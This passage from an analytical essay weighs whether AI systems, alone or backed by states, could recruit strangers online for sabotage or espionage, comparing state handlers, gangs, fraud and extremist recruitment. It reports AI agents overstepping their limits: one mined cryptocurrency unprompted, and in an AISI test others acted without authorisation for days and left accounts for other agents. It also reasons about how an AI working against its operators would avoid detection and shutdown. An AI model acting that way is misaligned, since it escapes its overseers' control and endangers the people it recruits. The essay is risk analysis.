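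Mass advertising may not need AI. UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord* reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that recruiters posted more than 20 million disguised job adverts on Discord, a chat platform, in 2026, mostly from one-time accounts. That is more than 60,000 a day, too many for people to type, but a simple program can post copies of the same text. Vot Tak gave the same total for adverts in job-search chats, so the two claims may share a source.

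There is no proof that states use AI to talk to recruits, but this is weak evidence that they don't. Police rarely catch handlers, and the messages on a recruit's phone don't show whether a person or an AI wrote them. The mix of Russian and Ukrainian that made Lavrynovych suspect that several people were behind El Money could also have come from a language model. States have an obvious reason to try automation, and private criminals have already tried it.

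### What a state has and an AI lacks

A state can pay recruits from its budget, but an AI acting alone would have to earn money, steal it or misuse someone's account. Krook cites an AI agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. Agents may therefore look for money unprompted, but mining cryptocurrency during training falls far short of having a wallet that can pay people reliably.

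A state also protects its handlers. El Money was probably in Russia, where British police could not arrest him. An AI runs on computers that somebody owns, and the owner or the authorities can switch the computers off if they find them. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. One agent had also left accounts and instructions that other agents found and used, so stopping one agent does not necessarily undo what it has done.

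States can also tolerate exposure. Yevhen Yerin of Ukraine's military intelligence has acknowledged that it runs similar operations in Russia, mostly with people who want money (LB.ua). Russia denies the accusations in Europe but keeps hiring after each arrest. An AI acting against its operators' wishes would have to stay undetected, because exposure could end the whole operation.

Handlers can also call on other people. Someone had to get a pistol to the man in Kharkiv and detonators to the locker in Vilnius. An AI without helpers could only give recruits tasks they could do with things they already had or could buy.

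An AI's clearest advantage is that it can hold many conversations at once, while an officer who has to meet his contacts can manage only a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people approached carries out an attack and that a handler spends half an hour on each person. One attack would then take a handler 500 hours, about 12 weeks of full-time work, but software could hold all the conversations in a day.

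But more conversations also mean more witnesses. If one person in 100 reports the approach, 1,000 conversations lead to about ten reports, and 100 conversations carry a 63 percent chance of at least one. A state can ignore most reports because they usually reveal only a username, but each report is a much greater risk to an AI trying to stay hidden. The ability to talk to thousands of people therefore helps a state that uses AI far more than it helps an AI acting alone.

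### Rival precedents

| Precedent | How it resembles recruitment by an AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs hired online by states | Strangers do physical harm for money on written orders | A state pays and protects the handler |
| Contract violence by gangs | Leaders advertise targets and prices to anyone willing | Gangs have weapons and can punish people who cheat them |
| Online fraud | Software already conducts some of the conversations | Victims usually lose money and do not attack anyone |
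| Extremist groups | Strangers can change what a person believes by messaging them | Members often act for a cause and may not need payment |
| Fake consultancies | Recruitment, work, proof and payment can all be digital | Only a few people have valuable information |

Online fraud is the best precedent for automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network whose members wrote messages with ChatGPT and also used an automated chatbot to try to entrap targets. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes one Russian-speaking man who used a version of Google's Gemini with its safeguards bypassed to write posts for a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, run a chatbot and steal passwords. Humans organised both schemes, so these cases are better guides to an AI with a sponsor than to one acting alone.

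Scammers can also push their victims into sabotage. LBC reports that early in the war Ukrainian scammers persuaded Russian pensioners to firebomb military offices. These victims act out of fear or confusion, so a campaign warning against easy money might not reach them.

Extremist recruitment is a better comparison for people who act out of belief. *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by the Singapore research school RSIS, warns of a future with "agentic proselytisers", AI systems that find vulnerable people and contact them through invented identities. The best-known real case involved an ordinary chatbot, which in 2021 encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail after he said he wanted to kill the Queen. Krook writes that the judge considered this encouragement part of the reason Chail acted. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which had not sought him out.

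The fake consultancies that the FBI attributes to people working for China, wittingly or not, may be a better precedent than the arson cases for an AI that recruits people to gather information. The recruit sends a report that software can read, and expects the client to be remote. No one has to deliver a weapon or assess a video of an attack. A language model could also ask follow-up questions, though it might struggle as much as a human to tell whether the recruit was making things up.

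The saboteurs are therefore the closest precedent for one danger, that strangers will do physical harm for pay on the orders of someone they cannot identify. Gangs are a close precedent too, but they rely more on reputation and the threat of violence. Fraud is more useful for judging how soon software might take over the conversations, because fraudsters have already started to automate theirs.

### Do amateurs' failures limit the danger?

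If untrained recruits often fail at their tasks, replacing the handler with software might change little. The evidence from the Roussev ring suggests that inexperience causes more failures than distance does, and an AI cannot make a nervous 20-year-old competent by writing him better messages.

Better advice might help attackers a little. Krook cites tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as people planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots tested gave help in more than half their responses. But people can already find bad advice online, and the tests did not measure whether the chatbots' help would have made an attack more successful.

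Riehle warned in The Moscow Times against overlooking recruits who are moving up to harder work, and the warning also applies to recruits directed by an AI. An AI handler could give small tasks to many people for months without tiring and keep the few who do well. It would also leave a longer trail of messages and payments, and police have used such records against recruits.

The objection is strongest for arson and bombing, which can fail in many ways. An AI acting alone might recruit people for much easier tasks. The agent in the AISI test needed a maintainer to approve code, and tasks on RentAHuman included opening accounts and taking photographs. An amateur can do any of these well enough, and may never learn that they caused harm.
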